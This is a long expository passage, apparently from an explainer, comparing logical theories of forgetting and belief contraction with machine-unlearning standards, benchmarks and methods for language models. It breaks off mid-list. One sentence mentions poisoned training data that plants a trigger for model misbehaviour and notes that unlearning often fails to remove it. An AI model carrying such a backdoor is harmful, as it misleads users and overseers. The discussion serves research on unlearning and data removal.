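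Both operations can affect an agent that had nothing to forget. The agent that has seen the patient list but not the letter knows p but not q, so it does not know whether p ∧ q. If it nevertheless forgets whether p ∧ q, and the chosen clause is p, it acquires worlds where Ana is not a patient. It then loses its knowledge of p by forgetting something it never knew. To avoid this, Fernández–Duque and colleagues define a version of "forgetting that π" that leaves the model unchanged unless the agent knows π. Unlike an event with a precondition, this one can always take place.

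Tautologies cannot be forgotten, because they are true in every world. A tautology such as p ∨ ¬p has no clauses left to falsify, so the definition has no choices to range over. Every statement then counts as true afterwards, as it would after an event that cannot happen. A specification would therefore have to require separately that π can be forgotten.

### Giving up a belief

Forgetting that π resembles belief contraction, which means giving up a belief without adopting its negation. The standard theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked together on changes in legal codes. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences with deductive closure and lays down postulates for removing one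 of them. Four of these matter most for comparing contraction with forgetting:

- **Success:** the agent no longer believes π, unless π is a tautology.
- **Inclusion:** the agent acquires no new beliefs.
- **Vacuity:** if the agent did not believe π, nothing changes.
- **Recovery:** if the agent then adds π to its beliefs again, it regains everything it lost.

Recovery is meant to prevent unnecessary losses, and it is the most disputed of the postulates. It seems right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a counterexample, in which a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must again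 believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

Fernández-Duque and colleagues prove a restricted form of recovery for forgetting that π. If the agent knew π, and its relation R is transitive, then any statement about atoms and knowledge that was true beforehand is true again after the agent forgets that π and someone announces π. This holds because forgetting makes only worlds where π is false newly possible for the agent, and the announcement removes exactly those worlds. The agent must have known π, because otherwise it would learn π from the announcement instead of returning to its earlier state.

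The Cleopatra example therefore applies to this operator too. If a reader who knows of the son and the daughter forgets that Cleopatra had a child, the only new possibility is that she had neither. Hearing that she had a child rules that out, leaving the reader knowing of both again. In machine unlearning, if forgetting one statement also removed other private facts, anyone who supplied that statement again would restore them all.

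Constructing a plausible contraction without recovery is still an open issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in July 2026. One candidate, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery, but it links unrelated beliefs. For any two beliefs that are not tautologies, giving up at least one of them means losing the other as well. If a scholar believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she could not give up without also losing the other.

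The AGM postulates also do not determine a single result. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) explains why in terms of worlds. An AGM contraction keeps the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs and adds the most plausible worlds where π is false. The postulates require a plausibility ranking of worlds but leave the choice of ranking open, so two developers could both satisfy AGM and still produce models that retain different beliefs.

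Even after we choose one exact contraction, a program may not be able to compute it. In *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024) study a broad class of logics and prove that any logic in the class that can express infinitely many inequivalent statements has some uncomputable AGM contractions. Ordinary propositional logic with finitely many atoms does not have this problem.

### Contraction after "it might be false"

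Belardinelli and Zhang bring contraction into dynamic epistemic logic without any ranking of worlds. In a variant of the example with Alice's office door, Bob says only that the door might be open, so Alice should merely suspend judgment. Their rule for contracting on φ has two cases:

- If the agent believes φ, it starts to consider every world in the model where φ is false, in addition to the worlds it already considered.
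- If the agent does not believe φ, the worlds it considers stay the same.

Without the second case, a remark that φ might be false could make agents who already had doubts about φ consider additional worlds and lose beliefs unnecessarily.

Logicians more commonly represent changes of belief with plausibility orderings, where the agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that the standard update for such orderings cannot produce Alice's change of mind. At first, she finds the closed-door world more plausible than the open-door world, and to suspend judgment she must come to find them equally plausible. The update ranks worlds first by the plausibility of the version of the event paired with each, and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties. So the closed-door world stays ahead if the versions are equally plausible, and otherwise the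 world paired with the more plausible version goes ahead. An ordering can rank the two worlds equally, but no update of this kind produces that ranking from Alice's original beliefs.

For beliefs about plain facts, the new contraction satisfies success, inclusion, and AGM's two postulates about conjunctions. All four can fail for beliefs about beliefs. For instance, after Bob's remark, Alice comes to believe that she does not believe the door is closed. She did not believe this before, so inclusion fails. Fg(p) conflicts with inclusion in the same way, because the agent comes to know that it does not know whether p.

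Success can fail if Bob instead says, "You might be wrong in believing that your door is closed." Alice stops believing it is closed, notices this, and concludes that she is not wrong in believing it. That conclusion is the belief Bob's remark was supposed to make her give up. Vacuity holds only in a stronger form, which requires that no agent believes φ in any world of the model. Recovery also fails in general.

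### Two ways to keep the rest

The contraction rule and Fg(p) are both exact, so we can compare them on the same case. Suppose the model contains all four worlds and the agent believes p and q, so it considers only w1 possible. Contraction on p adds w3 and w4, the worlds where p is false. Ana does not live in Leeds in w4, so the agent no longer believes q. Fg(p) adds only a copy of w1 with p made false, so the agent still believes q.

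Belardinelli and Zhang point out this kind of loss. In their example, Alice also believes that there is a department meeting in the afternoon, and Bob's remark about the door should not make her doubt it. In Ana's case, one could avoid the loss by contracting on q → p instead. That statement is false only in w3, so contracting on it would remove the belief in p and keep q. But Alice is with Clark, who does not know what she believes about either the door or the meeting, so the model has to represent several possible states of her beliefs, and each needs different worlds added to it. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that contracting on a single statement cannot make all of these additions.

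Their solution is a more general kind of event that specifies which new possibilities it adds for each starting point. If Alice believes that the door is closed and that the meeting will take place, the event adds only worlds where the door is open and the meeting still takes place. This preserves her unrelated belief about the meeting, but somebody has to decide in advance which beliefs are unrelated. These general events can also destroy introspection, leaving an agent unsure of what it believes.

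AGM's rankings explain why the two operations give different results for q. For plain facts, adding every world where p is false amounts to ranking all the excluded worlds as equally plausible. This is full-meet contraction in AGM, and Aravanis notes that critics object to how much it removes. Mukesh Dalal's ranking instead makes a world more plausible the fewer atoms must change to reach it from a world the agent already considers. Reaching w3 from w1 requires changing only p, whereas reaching w4 requires changing q as well. Contraction with Dalal's ranking therefore adds only w3 and leaves the agent with the same beliefs about plain facts as Fg(p) does.

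The match holds for any agent that believes p, provided that all combinations of atoms are available as worlds. The nearest worlds where p is false are then those that differ from one of the agent's own worlds only in p, and these are exactly the combinations that Fg(p) adds. So Fg(p) gives the same result for such an agent as Dalal's ranking would, although it uses no ranking. If the model contains no worlds where p is false, however, Belardinelli and Zhang's contraction has nothing to add and the agent still believes p, whereas Fg(p) creates the missing worlds.

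So far Fg(p) has preserved more than contraction, but contraction preserves more when an agent believes only the rule p → q and has no opinion about p. Contraction on p leaves this agent's beliefs unchanged, as the vacuity postulate requires, while Fg(p) removes the rule.

| What the agent believes beforehand | After contraction on p | After Fg(p) |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | Loses p and q, keeps p → q | Loses p, keeps q and p → q |
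| Only p → q | Keeps p → q | Loses p → q |

A developer who promises to make a model forget p and keep the rest could mean either operation, and no model can satisfy both in these cases. The promise is a specification only if the developer states which worlds the model should start to consider possible, and whether anything may change if the model did not already believe p.

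## Should the model end up ignorant, unaware, or as if never trained on the material?

Fg(p) and contraction differ in what else an agent loses along with p, but after either one the agent can still consider whether Ana is Dr Bell's patient. Unawareness forgetting removes p from the language that describes the agent's knowledge, so the agent can neither know the answer nor consider the question. The retraining standard specifies only which documents the model learned from, not what it can then answer or consider. A developer has to decide which end state a request calls for, because a model can reach one without reaching another.

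### Removing p from the language

*Knowledge Forgetting* (Zhang and Zhou, 2009) describes an S5 agent with a finite set Γ of statements about atoms and knowledge. Γ usually fits several possible-worlds models, each consisting of an actual world and the worlds the agent cannot rule out. Two models are alike except for p if they are bisimilar when p is ignored, as in the proof of the preservation theorem. For S5, this means that their actual worlds agree on every atom except p, and that every world in either model has a counterpart in the other that agrees with it on those atoms.

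Forgetting p turns Γ into a weaker description, Γ′. A model satisfies Γ′ exactly when it matches some model of Γ on everything except possibly p.

If the agent knows both Ana's doctor and her city, Γ is K(p ∧ q). With only these two atoms, Γ has one model, which contains only w1. The models that differ from it at most in p contain w1, w3 or both. These are exactly the models in which the agent knows q, so Γ′ is Kq.

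George Boole found a simpler method for statements without K in 1854. It replaces p with something true in one copy of the statement and something false in another, then joins the two copies with "or". Applied to p ∧ q, this gives q. But Zhang and Zhou show that the method fails for statements about knowledge. "The agent does not know whether p" becomes a contradiction under either replacement, so forgetting p would give contradictory knowledge to an agent that was merely ignorant.

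They also propose four postulates for forgetting. Call a statement p-free if it is equivalent to one in which p does not occur.

- **Weakening:** Γ′ follows from Γ.
- **Positive persistence:** every p-free statement that follows from Γ also follows from Γ′.
- **Negative persistence:** a p-free statement that does not follow from Γ does not follow from Γ′ either.
- **Irrelevance:** Γ′ is itself p-free.

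Zhang and Zhou prove that a description satisfies all four postulates if and only if it is the result of forgetting p. The four postulates therefore determine everything about Γ′ except its wording, whereas the AGM postulates for contraction leave open which plausibility ranking to use.

*A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (Delgrande, 2017) extends the idea to any logic with a well-behaved notion of consequence. To forget p, the agent keeps only the consequences of its knowledge that can be expressed without p. Suppose the agent knows that anyone in Dr Bell's appointment book is his patient, and that his patients live in Leeds. Let r be "Ana is in the appointment book", p be "Ana is Dr Bell's patient" and q be "Ana lives in Leeds". The agent then knows r → p and p → q. After forgetting p, it still knows r → q, that if Ana is in the appointment book, she lives in Leeds.

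Delgrande argues that forgetting in this sense is a different kind of operation from losing a fact, because it shrinks the agent's language, whereas an agent that loses a fact can still express it. Eiter and Kern-Isberner make the same distinction in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*. In their example, forgetting about white wine removes a word from the vocabulary, while forgetting that white wine goes well with fish removes one statement and is a form of contraction.

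The difference is easier to see in a language with names and properties than in one where each atom stands for a whole fact. Delgrande imagines a knowledge base which records that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry bushes flower. Climate change makes this false, and someone corrects it by first forgetting the words in the old statement. The agent then loses everything it knew about the size and colour of hummingbirds. Deleting only the sentence does not work either, because an agent that can no longer express "John is a student" in those words may still know that somebody is a student and is identical to John.

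### Where ignorance and unawareness agree

Ignorance forgetting and unawareness forgetting have the same effect on every statement that doesn't mention p. By the preservation theorem, Fg(p) leaves the truth of these statements unchanged, and by Zhang and Zhou's two persistence postulates, Γ′ entails the same ones as Γ. The model after Fg(p) also matches the old one except on p, so it satisfies Γ′.

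The agreement extends to several agents. Fang, Liu and van Ditmarsch (2018), in *Forgetting in multi-agent modal logics*, use the same definition for groups and prove that in S5, and in several weaker logics, a finite statement can always express what remains. They also recall that this fails for S4, a logic of agents that know what they know but may not know what they do not know. In S4, expressing what remains can require infinitely many statements, so nobody could write out in full what the agent should retain.

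The two kinds of forgetting differ on statements that contain p. After Fg(p) the agent does not know whether p, which was false before if the agent knew p. Fg(p) therefore violates weakening. It also violates irrelevance, because any statement of the agent's new ignorance must contain p. Zhang and Zhou object to earlier accounts of forgetting as ignorance, including *Introspective Forgetting*, but their worked example concerns an operation by Baral and Zhang. That operation makes an agent ignorant by adding one world where p has the opposite value, and the added world may differ in other ways too. An agent could therefore lose its knowledge of Ana's city while forgetting her doctor. Fg(p) avoids this defect because its copies change only p.

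Unawareness has a weakness as a specification that ignorance lacks. Γ′ follows from Γ, so everything in Γ′ was already true before the forgetting. For example, an agent that knows both p and q satisfies Kq, so a tester who checked only for Kq would pass an unaltered model. The tester must also establish that the model cannot express p, which is a requirement on its language rather than its knowledge. For ignorance forgetting, the specification includes ¬Kp and ¬K¬p, which the tester can check.

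Unawareness may also be short-lived. In *Forgetting Agent Awareness* (van den Berg, 2020), an atom can be true, false or undefined in a world, and an agent is unaware of an atom that is undefined. Forgetting an atom p deletes its value. If somebody mentions p afterwards, the agent becomes aware of it again, and each world splits into one where p is true and one where it is false. The agent cannot tell which is actual. This split is the same operation as the version of ignorance forgetting that makes two copies of each world, so asking an unaware agent whether Ana is Dr Bell's patient is enough to make it ignorant. Users can mention anything to a chatbot, so the practical difference between unawareness and ignorance is whether the model brings up the subject unprompted.

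### As if never trained on it

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models because the initial parameters and the order of the documents are random. The retraining standard therefore has to compare probability distributions. Under the definition that Yoon and colleagues adopt, an unlearning procedure is exact if, for every training set D and forget set F, its output has the same probability distribution as the output of training from scratch on D without F.

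Since this is rarely attainable for large models, researchers usually allow some difference. A common version, borrowed from the theory of data privacy, uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, it requires that

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and that the same hold with "unlearned" and "retrained" exchanged. If both numbers are zero, the distributions are identical. Now let ε be 1 and δ be 0.00001, and let S contain the models that answer "yes" when someone asks whether Ana is Dr Bell's patient. If 1% of retrained models would do so, at most about 2.7% of unlearned models may.

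The definition applies to a procedure, and nobody can tell from one finished model whether the procedure meets it, just as one throw isn't enough to tell whether a die is fair. The conditions for Fg(p), in contrast, concern what a particular agent knows.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this guarantee, exact or approximate. Their main complaint is that papers promise the removal of data and then report only that the model no longer gives the original answers. A model that refuses every question about the forget set does very well on such a test. A retrained model might do worse, because it would sometimes give a partly correct answer. They examine four widely used benchmarks:

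| Benchmark | What it measures | Comparison with a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | How probable the model finds correct answers relative to wrong ones | Yes, but several later papers leave it out |
| MUSE | Six criteria, including overlap with the original text and signs that a text was in the training data | For the signs of training data, but not for the overlap |
| RWKU | Whether questions, gap-filling and adversarial prompts still bring out real-world knowledge | No |
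| WMDP | Accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber security | No |

On this reading, RWKU tests how robustly a method suppresses knowledge, and WMDP tests whether it suppresses an ability. Yoon and colleagues think both aims are worthwhile and object only to calling both "unlearning". They would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each had its own guarantee and evidence. For claims about data, they recommend comparing the model with a retrained one or with the best available substitute, such as the last version saved before it was trained on the forget set.

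They also doubt that structured representations of knowledge, such as knowledge graphs, can make fact requests objective, because somebody still has to choose how far a removal should spread. Zhang and Zhou's theorem partly answers this objection, because there is only one way to forget p once the vocabulary is fixed. But the vocabulary is also a choice, and the hummingbird example shows how much depends on it.

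### A method with a proof

Most unlearning methods for neural networks come with no proof that they meet the retraining standard, even approximately. Earlier proofs relied on assumptions about the training objective that hardly any practical network satisfies. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, do without them. One version of their method works as follows:

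1. Shrink the trained model's parameters, if necessary, so that their overall size is at most C₀. This limits how far apart a model trained with the forget set and one trained without it can be.
2. Train on the remaining data for T steps. At each step, limit the size of the gradient (the direction and amount of the adjustment) to C₁ and add random noise to every parameter.
3. Continue with ordinary training on the remaining data until the model is accurate again.

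The noise blurs whatever difference the forget set made. With a learning rate of γ, the method meets the (ε, δ) standard if the variance of the noise at each step is

σ² = (9 log(1/δ) / (ε²T)) × (C₀ + C₁γT)²

Here C₀ reflects the gap at the start, and C₁γT reflects how much the two models could drift apart during the noisy steps. Taking more steps reduces the noise each one needs until T = C₀/(γC₁), beyond which the drift outweighs the benefit. The final stage cannot undo the guarantee because it does not use the forget set.

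The guarantee uses a slightly different comparison from Yoon and colleagues' definition. Koloskova and colleagues compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set and then put through the same noisy steps. This still ensures that the forget set has little influence on the outcome, but not that the result resembles an ordinary retrained model.

They tested the method on two small image classifiers, with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, removing a random tenth of the training data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On the larger network, reaching 30% accuracy took 6 passes through the data with retraining and 3 or 4 with the new method. Reaching 50% took 30 passes with retraining and 23 or 24 with the new method. In one run the noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, but the model overtook the retrained one within about one pass of ordinary training, so something useful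 had evidently survived the noise.

The savings were smaller in a more realistic test. Koloskova and colleagues took a larger network already trained on public images, replaced its last layer with three new ones, and applied training and unlearning only to those three. On a task with 100 categories, the method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. The guarantee covered the whole network only because none of the public images had to be removed. If Ana's letter were among the documents a language model first learned from, a developer could not leave the rest of the network out of the unlearning.

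Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes harder to apply as models grow. Each parameter receives its own noise, so for a given variance the overall size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while C₀ limits the size of the original model. Going from 4,000 parameters to 4 billion makes the noise a thousand times larger. Certified unlearning can therefore meet the retraining standard for small networks, but it is not yet practical for large language models.

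### When the standards conflict

Suppose the letter in the training data states that Ana is Dr Bell's patient and that she lives in Leeds. The developer removes the letter, and a tester applies each standard to the result.

| The resulting model | Ignorance forgetting of p | Unawareness forgetting of p | Retraining without the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still knows p, because a newspaper in the training data also reports it | Fails | Fails | Passes |
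| Has lost p but still knows q, which only the letter stated | Passes | Passes if it cannot express p either | Fails |
| Has lost both p and q, which only the letter stated | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Relaxing the retraining standard does not help in the newspaper case. If 95% of retrained models would answer that Ana is Dr Bell's patient, then with ε = 1 at least about 35% of unlearned models must also give that answer. A procedure that reliably made models forget p would violate the standard by removing too much.

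The address produces a conflict in the opposite direction. It is p-free, so the logic requires the model to keep it, but a model retrained without the letter would never have learned it. Van den Berg describes a related case, in which an agent learns p, infers q from it, and then becomes unaware of p. The agent still knows q even though the evidence is gone, and van den Berg leaves open whether that is desirable. Under the retraining standard, keeping q is undesirable if p came from the forget set and nothing else supports q.

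Some of a document's influence may not involve facts. A model might pick up Dr Bell's turns of phrase from the letter. Yoon and colleagues give the more serious example of poisoned data, planted to make a model misbehave in response to a certain trigger. They cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour. No statement about Ana describes a writing style or a trigger, so a model could satisfy every condition on p and q and still retain both.

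The standards also treat disclosure differently. A model that tells users it has forgotten who Ana's doctor is reveals that it once had this information. Ignorance forgetting doesn't have to lead to this disclosure. After Fg(p) the agent knows that it does not know whether p, but so does an S5 agent that never knew it. Answering "I don't know" therefore reveals nothing if the model says the same about people it has never encountered. The forgetting becomes detectable if the model recalls that it used to know, or if it refuses to discuss Ana but guesses about everyone else. The retraining standard rules out both behaviours if the letter was the only source on Ana, because a model trained without it would treat her like anyone else it had no data on. A specification based on Fg(p) would need a further condition to rule them out.

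The verdicts coincide only if the forget set includes every source of p, the model cannot infer p from what is left, and the forget set taught it nothing else. Even then, a retrained model might not know that it is ignorant. Yoon and colleagues note that it may produce a plausible but false answer because it lacks the relevant evidence. That would be acceptable under the retraining standard, which does not require accurate answers, but not under ignorance forgetting, which requires the agent to know that it does not know.

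### Which requests call for which end state

A privacy request may require any of the three. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) imagine a man, Dorian, falsely accused of fraud in anonymous forum posts. A language model has learned the accusations and repeats them even when users ask about something else. Dorian wants the model to lose the accusations but keep the information that he is an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. Retraining without the posts would suit him, since they are the only source of the accusations and contain nothing he wants the model to keep. Unawareness would also stop the model from bringing up fraud in unrelated conversations. Ignorance would suit him less, because "I don't know whether Dorian committed fraud" can sound like suspicion.

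The case for ignorance forgetting is strongest when a private fact is true and appears in many places. If Ana's diagnosis has leaked into a dozen documents, removing one of them doesn't help her. She cares whether the model knows the diagnosis, whatever the source, and she may want it to keep everything else it knows about her. Defenders of ignorance forgetting can add that an honest "I don't know" is better for users than the guess a retrained model might make.

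A defender of the retraining standard can reply that some people object to the use of their data whether or not anything leaks out. Aslam and colleagues compare this to a state that records where its citizens go and promises never to use the records. The citizens object to the state having the information at all. Aslam and colleagues also argue that we can reasonably ask more of developers than of people. Nobody can demand that a friend completely erase an embarrassing memory, because that is impossible, but a developer can at least in principle retrain a model.

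That argument is strongest for copyright, where the complaint is usually that a company used a work without permission. Artists objected that the image generator Stable Diffusion had learned their styles, and they asked for their works to be removed from its training data. Its developer, Stability AI, retrained the model from scratch for version 2.0. According to Aslam and colleagues, the company removed explicit images but left in the artists' works. They conclude that exact removal was feasible and that the company chose not to extend it to the artists. Fg(p) is of little use here because an artist's style is not a fact that a model could stop knowing. Unawareness comes closer, since a model that did not recognise an artist's name could not respond to a request for that artist's style, but it could still produce the style from a description.

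Aslam and colleagues also describe an easier remedy. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, sometimes reproduced public code almost word for word, so GitHub added a filter that blocks exact matches. A filter achieves none of the three end states, but this one may be enough for someone who objects only to verbatim copying.

For hazardous knowledge, the retraining standard is usually the weakest of the three, because it permits whatever the model could have worked out from the remaining chemistry textbooks. It works best for material with few substitutes, where a developer can keep the relevant documents out of training altogether. Ignorance forgetting removes the knowledge itself, but an agent that knows which step it is missing can look for it. This favours unawareness, because an agent without the relevant concepts cannot formulate the search. However, unawareness would probably also remove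 much useful knowledge, since a vocabulary broad enough to describe a nerve agent also describes pesticides and medicines.

Both kinds of logical forgetting can also leave dangerous knowledge in place. Suppose a model knows that a starting material yields an intermediate compound, and that the intermediate yields a weapon. If it forgets only the atom for the intermediate, it still knows that the starting material leads to the weapon, just as the agent with the appointment book could still connect it with Leeds. The persistence postulates require this, because the connection does not mention the intermediate.

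## Can a fact be forgotten while the facts that imply it are kept?

In the weapon example, a model forgot an intermediate step and kept the connection around it. Forgetting a conclusion raises a different problem, because the model may keep facts that let anyone work it out again. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but keep the fact that they have the same parents.

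### Ron and Ginny as a possible-worlds model

Three atoms are enough to represent the example:

- a: Arthur is Ron's father.
- b: Arthur is Ginny's father.
- s: Ron and Ginny are siblings.

Suppose the agent knows all three, so it considers only one world possible. In that world, it is also true that Ron and Ginny are siblings if Arthur is the father of both, so the agent knows this rule, (a ∧ b) → s, too. Fg(s) makes three copies of that world. In the third, s is false, but a and b are still true. So the agent still knows that Arthur is the father of both, but not whether they are siblings.

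The agent has lost the rule as well as s, because in the third copy Arthur is the father of both and they are not siblings. It could not have lost only s, since by deductive closure any agent that knows a, b and the rule also knows s.

Given what "father" and "sibling" mean, the third copy describes an impossible situation. The logic allows it because it treats atoms as independent, so every combination of truth values counts as a possible world. This caused no problem with Ana's doctor and her city, which can vary independently. Here it lets the operator keep both premises and drop the conclusion, even though the conclusion follows from them by definition.

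The operator breaks this connection only for Ron and Ginny. The rule about Fred and George does not contain s, so the preservation theorem protects it. After Fg(s), the agent may know that every pair of Arthur's children are siblings except Ron and Ginny. Someone who had learned the general rule would apply it to Ron and Ginny too, and so could a language model. In the logic, this amounts to announcing the rule after the forgetting, which removes the third copy, so the agent knows s again.

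If the agent is to keep the rule, it has to lose a premise.

| Operation | Worlds the agent then considers | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Fg(s) | a, b, s; a, b, ¬s | Both parent facts, but not the rule |
| Fg(s), then announcing the rule | a, b, s | Everything, including s |
| Fg(s) and Fg(a), then announcing the rule | a, b, s; ¬a, b, s; ¬a, b, ¬s | The rule and b |
| Fg(s) and Fg(b), then announcing the rule | a, b, s; a, ¬b, s; a, ¬b, ¬s | The rule and a |

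The last two operations both satisfy the request, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either. Fernández–Duque and colleagues similarly found no unambiguous way to choose which atoms to change when an agent forgets a compound statement. Belief contraction can avoid the choice by giving up both parent facts. If the modeller excludes every world that breaks the rule, contraction on s under Dalal's ranking adds the two worlds where Arthur is the father of only one of the two people and they are not siblings. The agent then believes only that at least one of the parent facts is true.

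### Removing enough premises

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) turned this problem into a test in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They list the facts a model knows and rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything that can be derived from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A method deeply unlearns a fact if the fact is not in the deductive closure of what the model retains.

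In their example, the fact to be forgotten is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. It follows from two other facts, that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier. (The inference rule ignores the possibility that Wyatt is Camila's stepchild.) If nothing else implied the target fact, removing it and either of these two facts would be enough to forget it.

Wu and colleagues call a set of facts a minimal deep unlearning set if removing all of it prevents the target from being deduced from the remaining facts, and removing only part of it does not. With only the three atoms and the rule, the Ron and Ginny example has two such sets, {s, a} and {s, b}. Larger families have many more. In the dataset Wu and colleagues built, a randomised search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts.

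Since any minimal set will do, their measure of success gives a method credit for the one it came closest to removing. If U is the set of facts that the model has lost, then

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ M| / |M| over all minimal sets M,

where the bars stand for the number of facts in a set. A model that has lost s and kept both parent facts has a recall of 1/2. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside the chosen M that the model still knows. Recall reaches 1 exactly when the model has deeply unlearned the target, so a recall of 0.8 means that the target still follows from what is left. In practice the figures are approximate, because finding every minimal set can take too long and some may be missing from the calculation.

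The dataset, EDU-RELAT, contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules about families. Wu and colleagues trained four language models on these facts and then tried to make each model unlearn a single family relationship, repeating this for 55 different relationships. They compared four methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, making the target less likely.
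- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the target less likely but limits how far the model can move from the original.
- Task vector overtrains a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters.
- Who's Harry Potter uses an overtrained copy to find which words to make less likely.

The table gives the average accuracy once recall had reached 0.8.

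| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Even the best combination lost 23% of the other facts when removing most of the facts that supported a target. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, so the additional damage came from removing the premises. For some targets, the model had to lose more than ten facts. The first three methods did better on the two larger models, and biographical facts survived better than family relationships, which resemble the targets more closely.

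### When the premises only make the fact likely

Rules can capture family relationships, but many inferences about the world are only probable. Wei, Niu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, 2025) therefore attach a degree of confidence to each fact and ask how strongly the remaining facts support the target. They chose 200 real-world facts that each of two models knew and applied five unlearning methods. They then questioned the unlearned models about related facts, following chains of up to three steps. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how well one could infer the target from the facts an unlearned model still affirmed. A method achieves what they call γ-knowledge unlearning if this score is at most γ.

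Counting the related facts reduced the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases, and by more than 30% in over half. In one case, unlearning left a model uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still had fairly high confidence that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the target fact from those two.

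This inference isn't logically valid, since a company can own a building that another architect designed. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, the model would pass unless someone had listed a rule connecting the facts. It would also pass a test based on Fg(p), because an agent with only those two facts still considers it possible that another firm designed the building. A strong hint therefore does not count as knowledge, though a person who wanted the fact removed might well think it should.

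Weakly held facts also supported the target. When Wei and colleagues counted only facts the model held with high confidence, unlearning appeared more effective because this left out part of the evidence. They also found that models keeping at least 80% of their answers about neighbouring facts tended to keep the support for the target. The facts near a target include both those a developer wants to preserve and those that can be used to infer the target.

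*GONE*, a benchmark by Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), scores these effects separately. It tests whether a model still outputs the target fact, whether it answers questions that reach the target through two or three linked facts, and whether it retains other facts about the same subject. These other facts must not include any that could support the target. If the target is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, they may include his birthplace but nothing about awards.

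Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, suppresses the target while training the model to keep its answers on ten closely related facts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NEDS scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions, where 1 means the model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones. NPO scored 0.635 and 0.406. But NPO kept far more of the unrelated facts, scoring 0.938 against 0.698 for NEDS and 0.728 for the original model. On Mistral-7B, NEDS scored 0.999 on multi-step questions, though the original model had already scored 0.582 because it got many of them wrong.

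A model can score perfectly on multi-step questions without achieving deep unlearning, which requires that nobody can deduce the target fact from the facts the model retains. The test shows that the model fails to combine those facts when asked, but the related facts that NEDS protects may include the premises, which a user could ask for one at a time and combine.

Some benchmarks also count a fact's consequences as leaks. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a model that should have forgotten Louis Joseph's French citizenship on which continent he was a citizen, and count the answer "Europe" as remaining knowledge. Fg(p) would require the model to keep this answer if "Louis Joseph was a citizen of a European country" is a separate atom, just as the agent kept Ana's city after forgetting the premise from which it had inferred the city. The answer narrows down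 the country but does not imply the forgotten fact.

The results varied widely with the form of the question. On Qwen3-14B, a method called PALU reduced accuracy by 80% on direct questions and by 67% on simple chains, but accuracy rose slightly on questions that require inferring that a premise is false because its consequence is false.

### Finding the paths and cutting them

Wang and colleagues also propose Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), a method for choosing which premises to remove. It only decides which facts go into the forget set, so it can be combined with any existing unlearning method.

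Their definition starts from the model's confidence in each fact t, written u(t), which they adjust to match how often the model is right. A supporting path P is a chain of facts that together support the target. Because the inference needs all of them, the path is only as strong as its weakest link:

C(P) = the smallest u(t) among the facts t in P.

A method deeply unlearns the target if it leaves both the model's confidence in the target and C(P), for every supporting path P, at or below a threshold γ. If γ is 0.3, a model could remain certain that Arthur is Ron's father, provided that its confidence that he is Ginny's father fell to 0.3 or below. Superficial unlearning requires only that confidence in the target be at or below γ.

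The definition judges each path separately, so it can understate what several weak paths reveal together. If four independent paths each had a 30% chance of being sound, there would be a 76% chance that at least one was sound, yet all four would pass at γ = 0.3. Wei and colleagues' judge avoids this because it evaluates all the supporting facts at once.

DUMIC builds its forget set in three stages:

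1. **Search.** Starting from the target's subject, such as Ron, it asks the model for related facts and notes whom or what the answers mention. It also uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to decode the model's internal activity, looking for people and things that the model represents but leaves out of its answer. It asks the model how each candidate is related to the subject, then repeats the process from there until it reaches the target's object, such as Ginny, or a maximum length.
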